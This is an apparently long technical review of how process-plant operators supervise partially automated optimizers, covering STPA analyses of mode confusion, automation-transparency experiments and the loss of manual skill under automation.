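*Engineering for Humans* (France and Thomas, 2017) proposed an extension to STPA in which analysts also ask why an unsafe action may have seemed right at the time. *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016), a set of slides from a joint project of General Motors and MIT, shows how it works. Analysts sort the operator's beliefs into those about the state of the process, its behaviour and the environment. Then they ask how the operator formed each belief and chose what to do.

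| Belief about | In the parking system | On the column | What could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The driver thinks the system is on when it has switched itself off | The operator thinks the optimizer has the steam when the loop has dropped to automatic | The loop's actual mode |
| Behaviour | The driver thinks the system will brake for an obstacle | The operator thinks the optimizer will hold back feed when it loses steam | The planned moves |
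| Environment | The driver sees an obstacle but doesn't realize it is in the car's path | The operator thinks the feed is as clean as it was this morning | A feed analysis |

This is probably the most useful of the extensions for partial control, because plants often respond to confusion by making the mode labels bigger. Labels can correct a mistaken belief about state, but they don't help an operator who knows that steam is disabled and is wrong about how the feed will behave.

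An operator with correct beliefs may still do the wrong thing. Green and colleagues consider a driver who knows that the parking system is on, that there is an obstacle ahead and that the system hasn't reacted. The driver may not know that the brake pedal still works, may try to switch the system off instead of braking, or may still be waiting for it to act. An operator who sees the impurity rising could similarly spend ten minutes trying to restart the optimizer when the column needs more steam now.

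### Air France 447

France and Thomas demonstrated their extension on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers switched from normal law to alternate law, a mode without the usual protection against stalling. One pilot pulled the nose up. According to Human Factors 101's *Air France Flight 447*, a specialist's account, the aircraft left its flight envelope, the range in which it can fly safely, within a minute of the autopilot disconnecting.

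The crew never recovered from the stall. AINonline's *Air France 447 Probe Raises Questions about Stall Warning Ergonomics* (2012), citing the investigators' final report, states that the stall warning sounded more than 70 times while the aircraft fell at up to 11,000 feet a minute. The aircraft's angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was between 35 and 45 degrees. That angle determines whether a wing stalls, but the cockpit did not display it directly, as Human Factors 101 notes.

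Nobody can ask the pilots what they believed, but Code7700's *Case Study Air France 447*, on a pilot's own website, suggests one explanation: pilots learn that the aircraft can't stall in normal law, and they spend all their flight time in it. A pilot could then miss the change to alternate law, which would be a mistake about state. Or the pilot could notice the change and still feel that pulling back was safe, which would be a mistake about behaviour. A clearer mode announcement would help only with the mistake about state, while practice in alternate law would help with the mistake about behaviour.

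*Lessons from the Air France 447 Disaster* (Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik, 2017) examines how cockpit automation limits the experience pilots can gain. Operators who have watched an optimizer control both feed and steam for months have the same difficulty, since they have hardly ever seen it control only one of them. The accident is a fairly easy test of the STPA extension, though, because everyone knew how the flight had ended, and it is much easier to find the beliefs that explain a known crash than to predict which beliefs will cause the next one.

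### Counting unsafe actions as automation takes over

*Engineering for humans*, France's master's thesis, compares four designs of the parking system, each more automated than the last. Green and colleagues counted the unsafe control actions in each design.

| What the system controls | Unsafe driver actions | Unsafe computer actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 42 | 5 | 47 |
| Steering and brakes | 41 | 13 | 54 |
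| Steering, brakes, gears and acceleration | 38 | 28 | 66 |
| All of these, and it responds to obstacles | 44 | 28 | 72 |

The driver has slightly more possible unsafe actions in the most automated design than in the simplest, and some of them are different. When the system takes over gears and acceleration, 11 of the driver's 41 unsafe actions disappear and 8 new ones appear.

Each design is rather like an enabled set. If the column behaves like the parking system, enabling another variable will replace part of the list of mistakes an operator can make more than shorten it. An operator may also work with several enabled sets in a shift, whereas a driver keeps the one design they bought. The counts don't show how likely or serious each action is, and another team might well have split or merged some of the actions.

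### Mode confusion, shared responsibilities and managers

*System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts STPA to systems in which people and automation share control. Its example is the autopilot of the Boeing 777, the type of aircraft in the Asiana accident. The analysis examines each controller's process model for sources of mode confusion and generates requirements to remove them. On the column, the models to compare are those of the operator, the optimizer and the steam loop. In the night-time scenario, only the loop's own model has the loop's mode right. Unlike Degani and Heymann's formal test, STPA doesn't need a model that a computer can run. Engineers can therefore use it before the software exists, but they can't check the result automatically.

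Operators may also bring a mental model from another machine. *The Use of System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on Novel Tiltrotor Aircraft* (Basnight, 2025) covers aircraft that take off like helicopters and cruise like aeroplanes. Most pilots trained on one or the other, so their expectations differ. The operator who came from an MPC unit and disabled the steam also carried over expectations from earlier work. The STPA for a plant that runs both kinds of optimizer should therefore include separate loss scenarios for people who transfer between them.

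Poh, Leveson and Copeland (2025), in *Designing Safe Highly Automated Human-Machine Systems Using an Stpa-Based Approach*, use the method earlier in the design. They identify everything that must be done to fly an advanced rotorcraft safely, then compare ways of dividing those responsibilities between pilot and automation. A plant could screen its enabled sets in the same way. For each set, engineers would ask who corrects the impurity, who watches the column's pressure and who responds if the feed changes. If a responsibility was unassigned, or if the operator and optimizer could each leave it to the other, the engineers would add a rule or remove the set from the list.

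In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, Harrington (2025) argues that being human hasn't proved enough for engineers to spot problems for human users, though they often assume it is. The thesis provides scenario templates, based on human factors research, for analysts without training in that field. It also extends France's work from operators to the managers and organizations above them, with a case study of over-the-counter medical tests in the United States.

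Under partial control, including the operator's manager in the analysis could explain a clamp that otherwise seems careless. Suppose the manager checks only the optimizer's service factor. An operator who distrusts the optimizer's changes to the feed then has a reason to clamp the feed instead of switching the optimizer off, because the clamp leaves the service factor at 100%. The manager's report should therefore show how long each variable was clamped.

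### Does STPA find what other methods miss?

Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA and so are not neutral, claim that in every comparison so far it has found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost.

Aviation authorities have also tried STPA. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes a project with about 20 experts from the FAA, NASA, the European and Brazilian aviation authorities and the UN's aviation agency. The experts learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already been through standard safety assessments. The project then compared the STPA results and the standard assessments with problems that had emerged in service and that neither group of assessors had known about.

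The participants found real flaws in design, requirements and human interaction that the earlier teams had missed. All who answered thought STPA gave them a stronger way to identify assumptions about human factors and automation. Most believed it would have caught the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice.

Keeping the known problems hidden made this a much better test than analysing a famous accident. The opinion about the 737 MAX is weaker evidence, because the participants had discussed the causes of the accidents before they gave it. The report's conclusions also rest on surveys of a small group, which did not apply STPA to a full certification project. Its lead author, John Thomas, co-wrote the handbook. The report supports using STPA alongside a plant's existing methods more than it supports replacing them.

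The evaluation also shows how much depends on the analysts. Thomas and Van Houdt say that a team typically needs an experienced facilitator, that becoming one usually takes years of leading large STPA projects, and that success is limited without one. Few plants will have one on site. Harrington's templates can help a team ask better questions about operators, but they can't supply facts about the optimizer. A team that didn't know that the policy lacked an input for the enabled set would have no reason to write the scenario in which the operator disables steam.

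### No probabilities

STPA doesn't estimate how often an unsafe action will happen. Leveson and Thomas defend this by arguing that people are very bad at judging the likelihood of unusual events, and that software and human behaviour don't have failure rates the way a pump does. They have seen project teams dismiss reasonable scenarios as too unlikely.

STPA doesn't estimate how often each problem occurs, which a plant with a limited budget needs to know when deciding what to fix first. Suppose the steam loop loses its setpoints 12 times a year, while someone disables steam while the feed is rising only once every two years. The first event is 24 times as common, but STPA would list both with the same hazard. The handbook suggests ranking results by the losses they lead to, which doesn't help when the losses are the same. The DCS log could provide the frequencies of mode changes and switches,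 but it can't show what the operator believed at the time.

### Too many modes to list

A more fundamental objection, from Harel (2026) in *STPD*, is that engineers can't list every unsafe control action in advance, because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables. AI components make the problem worse because their behaviour may change while the system is in use.

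One STPA entry can cover many of the operator's possible switching actions. An optimizer with eight variables has 256 enabled sets, and from each of them the operator can switch any of the eight variables on or off, which makes 2,048 possible switching actions, not counting clamps. A context such as "steam disabled and feed enabled" fixes two variables and leaves six free, so one entry covers 64 of the 256 sets. The parking study also suggests that much of an analysis carries over from one design to another, since its two most automated designs had 60 unsafe actions in common.

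The saving depends on the analysts grouping the right sets. If another of the eight variables could also remove the impurity, the action would be unsafe in only 32 of the 64 sets, the ones where that variable is also disabled. If the policy is nonlinear, the action's safety might also depend on the feed rate or the weather. Harel is therefore right that nobody can show the list is complete, but an incomplete list can still be useful.

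The objection that AI components change is much stronger for an optimizer that keeps learning in service than for one whose policy a supplier replaces once a year. With yearly replacement, engineers know when to repeat the analysis, and they can find the parts that need attention because STPA links every requirement to an unsafe action and a hazard. If the optimizer keeps learning, a condition such as "while the policy keeps raising feed" might be false when the analysts write it and true a month later.

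Harel proposes that engineers define a limited number of operating scenarios, each specifying the modes that the system's parts should be in, and that the system check for mismatches as it runs. One of his examples is an incident at Kandahar in 2001, when someone changed the battery in a GPS unit used for targeting. The unit reset and replaced the target's coordinates with its own. A plant optimizer could similarly lose an operator's clamp if it restarted with its default limits.

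On the column, the scenario "both variables under optimizer control" would require the steam loop to be in remote cascade. When the loop dropped to automatic at 02:10, the system would detect the mismatch at once and could switch to a cautious mode in which the feed can't rise. This useful check is close to one of the requirements from the STPA analysis. However, a small fault can stop most of the optimization, as it can with a short list of tested sets. Harel acknowledges that the approach depends on how well engineers define the scenarios and that it still needs formal development and testing. It also requires some of the foresight that he doubts engineers have.

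Harel associates STPA with "Safety-I", the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's name for an approach that concentrates on preventing things from going wrong. Leveson (2020) had already rejected the category in *Safety III*, arguing that it bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. Leveson may be right, but there is still the practical question of how many contexts a team can examine for a large optimizer.

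### What the requirements assume about operators

Operators could still lose track of the optimizer in a plant that meets every requirement in the two scenarios. The message about the dropped steam loop helps only if the operator reads it, understands it and adds steam in time. On Air France 447, the stall warning sounded, but the crew did not recover from the stall.

STPA's list of causes includes correct feedback that a person ignores or misinterprets, and analysts can respond with a louder alarm, a clearer message or an automatic cut in feed. But they can't use STPA to estimate whether one operator in 50 will miss the new message or one in three. To find out, engineers would have to run the 02:10 failure on a simulator with operators who don't know it is coming, show the message to only some of them, and count how many in each group add steam before the impurity passes its limit.

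## Whether explanatory displays improve operators' performance

Researchers have run many experiments like the simulator test of the dropped steam loop, but with automation for nuclear plants, ships and military drones instead of plant optimizers. Most tested automation transparency, the principle that a display should let people see what the automation is responsible for, what it is doing and why. Transparency often helps people judge automated advice, but it can also make them more willing to accept advice that is wrong.

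### How researchers measure mode awareness

Researchers infer mode awareness because they can't observe it directly. They can pause a simulation, blank the screens and ask questions such as "Who is setting the steam now?" They can change a mode without warning and time how long the operator takes to notice. Eye trackers show whether the operator looked at the mode label. Researchers also count errors, such as when an operator waits for the optimizer to correct the impurity after the optimizer has lost control of the steam.

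In *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, Plum and Shi (2025) discuss these measures for automated cars and know of no standard method. Asking operators who is setting the steam tests only whether they know the active mode, so researchers also have to ask what the optimizer will do in that mode, for example if the feed gets dirtier.

The measures can disagree because behaviour depends on more than awareness. Plum and Shi give the example of a driver who sends a text message while the car is only assisting with the driving. The driver may believe the car is driving itself, or may know that it isn't and text anyway. People with a mistaken belief can also do the right thing by chance. Suppose three operators face the dropped steam loop:

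| Operator | Looks at the loop's mode | Says who is setting the steam | Adds steam | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Wrong | No | Saw the label but didn't take it in |
| B | Yes | Right | No | Thinks the impurity will come down by itself |
| C | No | Wrong | Yes | Always adds steam when the impurity climbs |

Only B knows the mode. A researcher who relied on eye movements would also count A as aware, and one who relied on errors would count only C.

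Testing operators' knowledge with questions also has weaknesses. If there are two possible answers and 70% of operators choose the right one, as few as 40% may know it, because half of the other 60% would guess correctly. A question about the steam also reminds operators to watch it for the rest of the session. Plum and Shi therefore recommend combining several measures.

In a 2009 experiment, the Halden Reactor Project, a nuclear research programme in Norway, looked for moments when crews had lost touch with the plant. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) reports that the researchers used awareness scores, task performance, video and simulator logs, interviews, and a button that an expert observer pressed when a crew seemed to lose track. They found 17 probable cases, against 127 in which the crew had kept up. After experts examined the 17 more closely,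 Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the loss of performance they had expected was absent, although the first screening alone would have indicated a problem.

### Experiments with licensed nuclear operators

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) provides the most relevant evidence. It reports three experiments in which licensed crews ran a simulator of a complete nuclear plant. Greg Jamieson also worked on the MPC Elucidator.

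In two of the experiments, the displays showed what individual components of the automation were doing, including controllers, interlocks and programs that switch groups of equipment on or off in a fixed order. The crews appeared to perform better with these displays. This benefit did not appear in the remaining experiment, where a program carried out the operating procedures itself and separate displays showed its work. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about applying the principle to automation that acts as an agent.

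The two successes may be weaker evidence than they seem. *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Skjerve and colleagues, 2002) reports two Halden experiments in which licensed operators dealt with automation malfunctions. The experiments compared an interface that described the automation's activity in graphics and words with one that left operators to infer it. The first experiment showed no clear effect on performance but suggested specific changes to the design. The second showed a clear effect.

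These are probably the same two experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson analysed, since the programme, the type of simulator and the comparison all match. If so, one experiment showed a clear benefit and the other showed a benefit only in a later analysis. A first version of a display can also fail and a later one succeed, which suggests that the quality of a display matters as much as the principle behind it.

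*Visualisering og grensesnitt* (Johnsen, 2011), a collection of conference material, reproduces Jamieson's slides on what appears to be the experiment that found no benefit. In that experiment, a program took a reactor from a cold start to half power. A display showed the program's planned activities, its progress and the details of its current step. When a problem arose, the program paused and held the plant steady until the operator solved the problem and pressed "Continue".

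Crews performed about the same overall with the program as without it, but they were worse at detecting problems with it. They trusted the automation more when they had the displays, and they generally liked them. They said the displays gave a good overview and helped them predict what would happen next, although the program's strategy was unclear while it was paused. Asking operators only whether they liked the displays would not have revealed the poorer detection.

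The cause of the poorer detection is unclear. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, treat the experiment as evidence that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. But the slides compare performance with and without the program, so the program itself may have been the distraction. The operators had also never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant, and the experiment varied staffing, overview displays and scenario difficulty too.

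The steam loop resembles the components in the successful experiments, while the optimizer plans and acts across several loops, as the start-up program did. The Halden results therefore support showing each loop's actual mode and the source of its setpoint more strongly than they support showing a page of the optimizer's planned moves and the reasons for them.

These findings don't support hiding the automation. Skraaning and colleagues discuss a function in the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the aircraft's nose down without any indication to the pilots. Boeing left it out of the flight crew's manual because it expected the function to work reliably in the background. In two fatal accidents, a faulty sensor triggered it, and the pilots struggled against a function whose activity they could not see. By contrast, electronic stability control in cars works silently and saves thousands of lives a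 year. Whether people need to see automation depends largely on whether they will have to correct it, and the operators of an optimizer regularly do.

### AI advice in simulated process plants

The experiments closest to a chemical control room used a simulated formaldehyde plant. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) compared 47 participants with and without AI support. The AI support used a probabilistic model, built by experts, to detect abnormal conditions and their likely causes. A reinforcement learning agent then recommended a control action, and the participant received a procedure with specific values to enter.

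Abbas and colleagues report lower perceived workload and better awareness of the situation with the support in the scenarios they tested. They also cite an earlier experiment in which 32 graduate students used a support system to identify the right procedure for an abnormal event in a nuclear plant. The system reduced both errors and decision time by 25%.

*Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a larger experiment with a simulated formaldehyde plant. It had 92 participants in four groups of 23, each with a different level of support. Only the most advanced level included AI. The participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25. The 47 people in the other paper may well be two of these groups, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence.

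These experiments show that AI support can help inexperienced people deal with alarms, but not whether explanations help, because the group without explanations also had no AI advice. A participant may have done better simply because the system supplied the right number. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to give both groups the same recommendations but give only one group the reasons.

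As of 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which people supervised a learned controller in a process plant with and without explanations. The best evidence on explanations themselves comes from studies involving ships and drones.

### Understanding, speed and workload

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments that compared different degrees of transparency. Just over half were military and only one was nuclear. The reviewers found a general trend towards better awareness and performance without extra workload, both when people responded to an automated proposal and when they supervised automation. They did not extend this conclusion to people who only monitored. Results also varied with how well designers had built the extra information into the displays people were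 already using, which might help explain why the separate displays at Halden did so little.

Explanatory displays can improve operators' understanding but take longer to read. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings, shown at four levels of transparency. With more transparency, the navigators understood the situation better and their workload did not rise, but they took longer to understand the display when it included the system's reasoning. A plant operator usually has a few extra seconds to read why the steam is falling, but the delay could matter during an upset with several such messages.

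Eight of the 17 experiments in the review used the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model. It divides information into three levels: what the automation is trying to do, why, and what it expects to happen. On the column these might be "cut the steam by 2", "the feed is disabled and the product is too pure" and "impurity will rise to its limit in 40 minutes".

Skraaning and colleagues are not convinced by the tests of this model. Performance and trust sometimes improved with each level, but workload hardly changed in most studies. Only one of the experiments they list found the predicted gains in awareness, and they describe those gains as small. (They print the effect sizes as 0.6–0.7, which would be enormous on the scale they use, so they presumably meant 0.06–0.07.) The results are also hard to compare because designers put the same information at different levels in different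 studies. DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, similarly notes in a review that the most transparent display was not always the best.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a more favourable result. In the experiment, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. An automated adviser recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. For half of the missions, the display showed only the weight the adviser gave to speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. For the other half, it also showed how conditions such as rain had affected the calculation and the adviser's predictions for each vehicle. With the fuller display, the students decided faster and more accurately, and reported less workload and more trust.

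Even this finding hasn't appeared in every experiment. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) used a similar task and found no benefit from a fixed high level of transparency, but they did find one when they pooled their results with the group's earlier experiments. The effect is probably real but so small that it may not be detectable in a single experiment.

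### When explanations make wrong advice more convincing

A higher trust rating is an improvement only if the automation deserves that trust. Operators show appropriate trust when they accept the automation's correct moves and reject its wrong ones, so researchers have to count the two kinds of decision separately.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* summarizes several experiments on how transparency affects people's use of automated advice. In two of them, by Tatasciore and colleagues in 2023 and by Tatasciore and Loft in 2024, greater transparency made people better at telling good advice from bad but also more inclined to agree with whatever the automation advised. Most of the gain came from accepting more correct advice, not from rejecting more wrong advice. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, people with more transparency rejected less of the wrong advice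 and became worse at distinguishing it from correct advice.

An invented example shows how average accuracy can hide this. Suppose an adviser makes 100 recommendations, of which 75 are right.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60 of 75 (80%) | 10 of 25 (40%) | 75 |
| With explanations | 72 of 75 (96%) | 13 of 25 (52%) | 84 |

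Researchers measure how well people tell right advice from wrong with d′ = z(H) − z(F). H is the share of right advice they accept, F is the share of wrong advice they accept, and z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. Here d′ rises from about 1.1 to 1.7 with explanations. People make nine more correct decisions, but they also accept three more pieces of wrong advice.

Whether explanations help overall depends on how often the automation is right. If only 25 of the 100 recommendations were right and the percentages stayed the same, people would make 65 correct decisions without explanations and 60 with them. Explanations reduce the number of correct decisions when fewer than about 43% of the recommendations are right. An optimizer is unlikely to be wrong that often with all its variables enabled, but a learned policy might be when it runs with an untested combination of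 enabled variables. Operators most need to be sceptical in that mode, and explanations could do the most harm there.

Knowing more about the automation in advance can have a similar effect. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) told some participants in a simulated ship collision task which features of the traffic an imperfect aid took into account. These participants followed the aid more and performed better as a result. Following the aid more was the right response in that task, but the same instructions might have hurt performance with a worse aid.

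Showing operators how confident the automation is has had mixed results. In the 2024 drone experiment, about half of the students were told whether the adviser was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. When confidence was lower, these students rejected more wrong advice, but they also rejected more right advice and took longer, so there was no overall benefit. The result was better in an earlier experiment with pilots and icing, where pilots who saw the system's changing confidence were less prone to follow it blindly. But many of them rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was correct.

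A learned optimizer could show its operator how closely the current set of enabled variables resembles the sets it was trained on. But if the display labels the current set "unfamiliar", the operator might ignore a good steam move. The label would be more useful if it came with something the operator could check, such as whether the DCS accepted the last feed move.

### How far these results reach partial control

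In most of these experiments, people accept or reject a recommendation, or watch automation that is entirely on or off. A column operator can also take over the feed and leave the steam with the optimizer, which changes what the optimizer does next. If the operator does this in response to an explanation of the steam move at 10:00, that explanation may no longer apply at 10:05.

The drone adviser also gave the students up to 25 seconds to check each recommendation, and nothing happened until they chose. A closed-loop optimizer applies its moves whether or not anyone has read the explanation. Its operator first has to notice that there is something to judge, which the drone experiments did not test. The Halden experiments with component displays are closer to this situation because operators had to spot malfunctions among many automatic devices, but they did not choose which variables an optimizer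 could move.

Mode changes are a known gap. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) lists ways people and automation can fail together, including automation entering unexpected or hidden modes and automation masking a component fault. Both can happen on the column, where a clamp creates a hidden mode and an optimizer that adds steam can mask a fouled reboiler. Halden has set up a compact laboratory where single operators face such failures on a simulated small reactor, and its researchers plan to test what helps the operators cope.

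For now, the experiments justify showing operators the enabled set, the limits and the actual mode of each loop, because operators need these facts and can check them. The case for displaying the optimizer's reasons is weaker, because although reasons may improve understanding, nobody has shown that they help operators catch a bad move by an optimizer that controls only some of the plant's variables.

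### An experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive experiment would use experienced plant operators and a realistic simulator. The operators would first need enough practice, perhaps several shifts, to get used to the optimizer. Otherwise the researchers could not separate the effect of the displays from the effect of the automation being new, which was the problem at Halden in 2009.

The researchers would randomly assign operators to four groups. The first would see ordinary mode labels. The second would also see current and normal limits and planned moves, and the third would see all of this plus the reasons for each move. The fourth would see ordinary labels but get extra practice with missing variables, so that the experiment also compared displays with training.

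During each session, the enabled set would change several times, sometimes on the operator's own command and sometimes without warning. On the feed-and-steam column, the events could be:

| Event | Right response | What a mistake would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Feed disabled; optimizer cuts steam from +3 to −2 | Leave the steam alone | Distrust of a correct but surprising move |
| Feed disabled; faulty optimizer keeps steam at +3 | Take over the steam and cut it | Too much trust in the optimizer |
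| Steam loop drops to automatic; feed gets dirtier by 2 | Add 2 units of steam by hand | A missed mode change |
| Steam still clamped at +4 from the last shift; feed gets dirtier by 2; optimizer cuts feed to +4 | Find the clamp and ask whether it is still needed | Failure to trace a move to its cause |

The first two events matter most because the mode is the same in both. An operator who always leaves the optimizer alone or always intervenes would get only one right. Only an operator who can tell a good steam move from a bad one would get both right. In the faulty case, the group that sees explanations should receive a plausible but wrong one, such as "steam needed to clean up extra feed", to test whether explanations raise reliance on bad moves here as well.

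The researchers would record whether and when operators noticed each event, where they looked, what they did, and how heavy they found the workload. They could ask most questions after each event, so that the questions didn't give it away. They would also need to vary the order of events between operators, since someone who has just seen the steam loop drop out will watch it closely from then on. For the same reason, the fairest way to compare groups is by how each operator responds to their first unexpected event.

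The US Army's aeromedical research laboratory (USAARL) has used part of this design with 24 army aviators. Each completed four sessions, one for each combination of display (showing or hiding the automation's state and reasoning) and switching (voluntary or forced). Testing everyone on every combination requires fewer people, but it would spoil the surprises in the column experiment.

Comparing separate groups requires many more operators. If 50% of operators with ordinary labels noticed the dropped steam loop and 80% did with a better display, researchers would need about 39 operators per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Four groups would take about 156 operators, so several companies would probably have to cooperate. If only 60% noticed the dropped loop with the better display, each group would need almost 390 operators.

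The results could also favour different remedies for different plants. If operators with extra practice did as well as those with better displays, a plant with a good simulator might not need new screens. If showing reasons led operators to accept the faulty steam move more often, designers should show only limits and planned moves. If nearly all the mistakes happened in one or two enabled sets, removing those sets would be simpler than explaining them.

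## Whether partial control keeps operators able to take over

An operator who notices that the steam loop has dropped out still has to run the column by hand, perhaps after months of leaving it to the optimizer. Partial control might help, because an operator who always sets the feed has at least one variable to practise on and a reason to watch the column. But it might also leave the operator with the variables that are hardest to control and a poor picture of how the whole column responds.

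### How operators lose the feel for a process

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made the classic case for doubting that partial automation keeps operators able to take over, mostly with process plants in mind. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate, and the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, including taking over when the automation can't handle a situation. Since that usually means something is wrong with the process, the operator needs more skill than usual but has had little chance to practise.

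Bainbridge says that manual skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how far to move a variable and when. In the studies she cites, experienced operators brought a process smoothly to a new level with few moves, while under inexperienced operators it swung back and forth around the target. An experienced operator who has only watched the process for a long time may perform like a beginner.

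On the column, poor timing is enough to cause such swings. Suppose the impurity is 2 above its limit. A unit of steam lowers it by 1, but the analyser takes 20 minutes to show the effect. Every 10 minutes, the operator checks the reading and adds as much steam as seems necessary, or cuts steam if the product looks too pure.

| Minutes | Impurity reading, relative to the limit | Operator's steam move |
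|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | +2 |
| 10 | +2 | +2 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | −2 | −2 |
| 40 | −2 | −2 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | +2 | +2 |

After an hour the column is back where it started, and the cycle repeats. An operator with better timing would add 2 units once and wait 20 minutes. If the operator also overestimates how much steam the column needs, the swings grow. Bainbridge adds that unpractised operators have trouble telling whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own misjudged adjustment.

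Richard McCormick of Mick Automation, a firm that has worked with MPC since the 1990s, told Control Global that operators quickly lose this feel. He also says MPC removes the safety margin that some control systems leave between the process and its limits. An operator who takes over the column therefore finds the impurity already at its limit, with no room for error. McCormick gives no measurements, but his account matches Bainbridge's.

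Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. At Yokkaichi, a learned policy has adjusted two valves for more than four years, so newer operators may never have adjusted those valves by hand for long.

### Losing the picture of the plant

According to Bainbridge, operators who control a process by hand remember what they have concluded about it and what they intend to do next, rather than raw readings. This understanding takes time to build, and some operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop it. An operator who has to take over at once must act without it.

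Watching the screens is a poor substitute. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch closely for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Automation can also hide a growing problem by compensating for it. If the feed gradually gets dirtier, the optimizer raises the steam from +3 to +5 and the impurity stays at its limit. An operator who takes over at that point can't add any more steam.

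Setting one variable by hand may solve only part of this problem. Bainbridge says manual operators notice odd behaviour in the variables they watch to do their job, but may be just as poor at noticing changes in the others. An operator who sets the feed will probably watch the feed flow but could still miss the rising steam.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the effects of leaving people "out of the loop", watching decisions instead of making them. Participants did a navigation task with different amounts of control over an expert system, a program that uses stored knowledge to make or suggest decisions. After the expert system failed, low awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions. Endsley and Kiris concluded that automation had probably reduced awareness by making people process information passively instead of actively. How much awareness people lost depended heavily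 on how much control they kept, which favours leaving some decisions to the operator.

### Does more automation make takeovers worse?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarize their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. DOA stands for degree of automation, which is higher when the automation does more to gather and analyse information, and to choose and carry out actions. Their main finding, which they call the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder, is that more automation improves performance while the automation works but makes performance worse when it fails.

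For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by each outcome, then correlated the rankings. A correlation of +1 means the outcome always rose with automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
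| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The individual experiments disagree considerably. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, manual performance after a failure and awareness both fell as the degree of automation rose (a correlation of −0.84 for each). In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which used a dynamic control task, awareness rose with automation (+0.60) and manual performance after a failure hardly changed (+0.03).

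The damage seemed greatest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. Across the six experiments that covered this change, the average correlation with manual performance after a failure was −0.90. However, the individual results suggest that only two of the six measured manual performance after a failure. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch ran both, and reported one in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012). This is weak evidence for a general threshold. If the threshold is real, partial control doesn't avoid it, because the optimizer still chooses and makes every move for the variables it controls.

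A larger experiment has since supported part of the lumberjack effect. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025), Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues had 204 students direct simulated air traffic. For half of them, the automation kept aircraft apart by itself. For the other half, it only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether to act. Both versions missed six of the 30 conflicts. The students with less automation resolved the missed conflicts faster, perhaps because they had been making the same kind of decision all along.

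The students' condition mattered too. They resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when their workload or fatigue was higher than their own average.

### The dispute over experienced operators

Most of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis tested students, and only three tested experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a simulator of a complete nuclear plant in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. The crews carried out test procedures on a pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Their awareness improved with more automation. The researchers did not find the expected effects on workload or on performance during a failure.

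Wickens and colleagues reply that this wasn't a proper test. A valve failed to close, but the computer support kept working, so the crews never had to take over from failed automation. To measure awareness, the researchers asked the crews which readings were important, not what the readings were. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a difference in performance. The crews' own ratings of being out of the loop did follow the pattern expected from the lumberjack effect.

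The objection about the valve matters most for the column. If the steam valve sticks, an MPC that has been given this information can still help by cutting the feed, so more automation may well be useful. But if the steam loop drops to automatic, the operator has lost part of the automation, and the nuclear experiment provides little evidence about that case.

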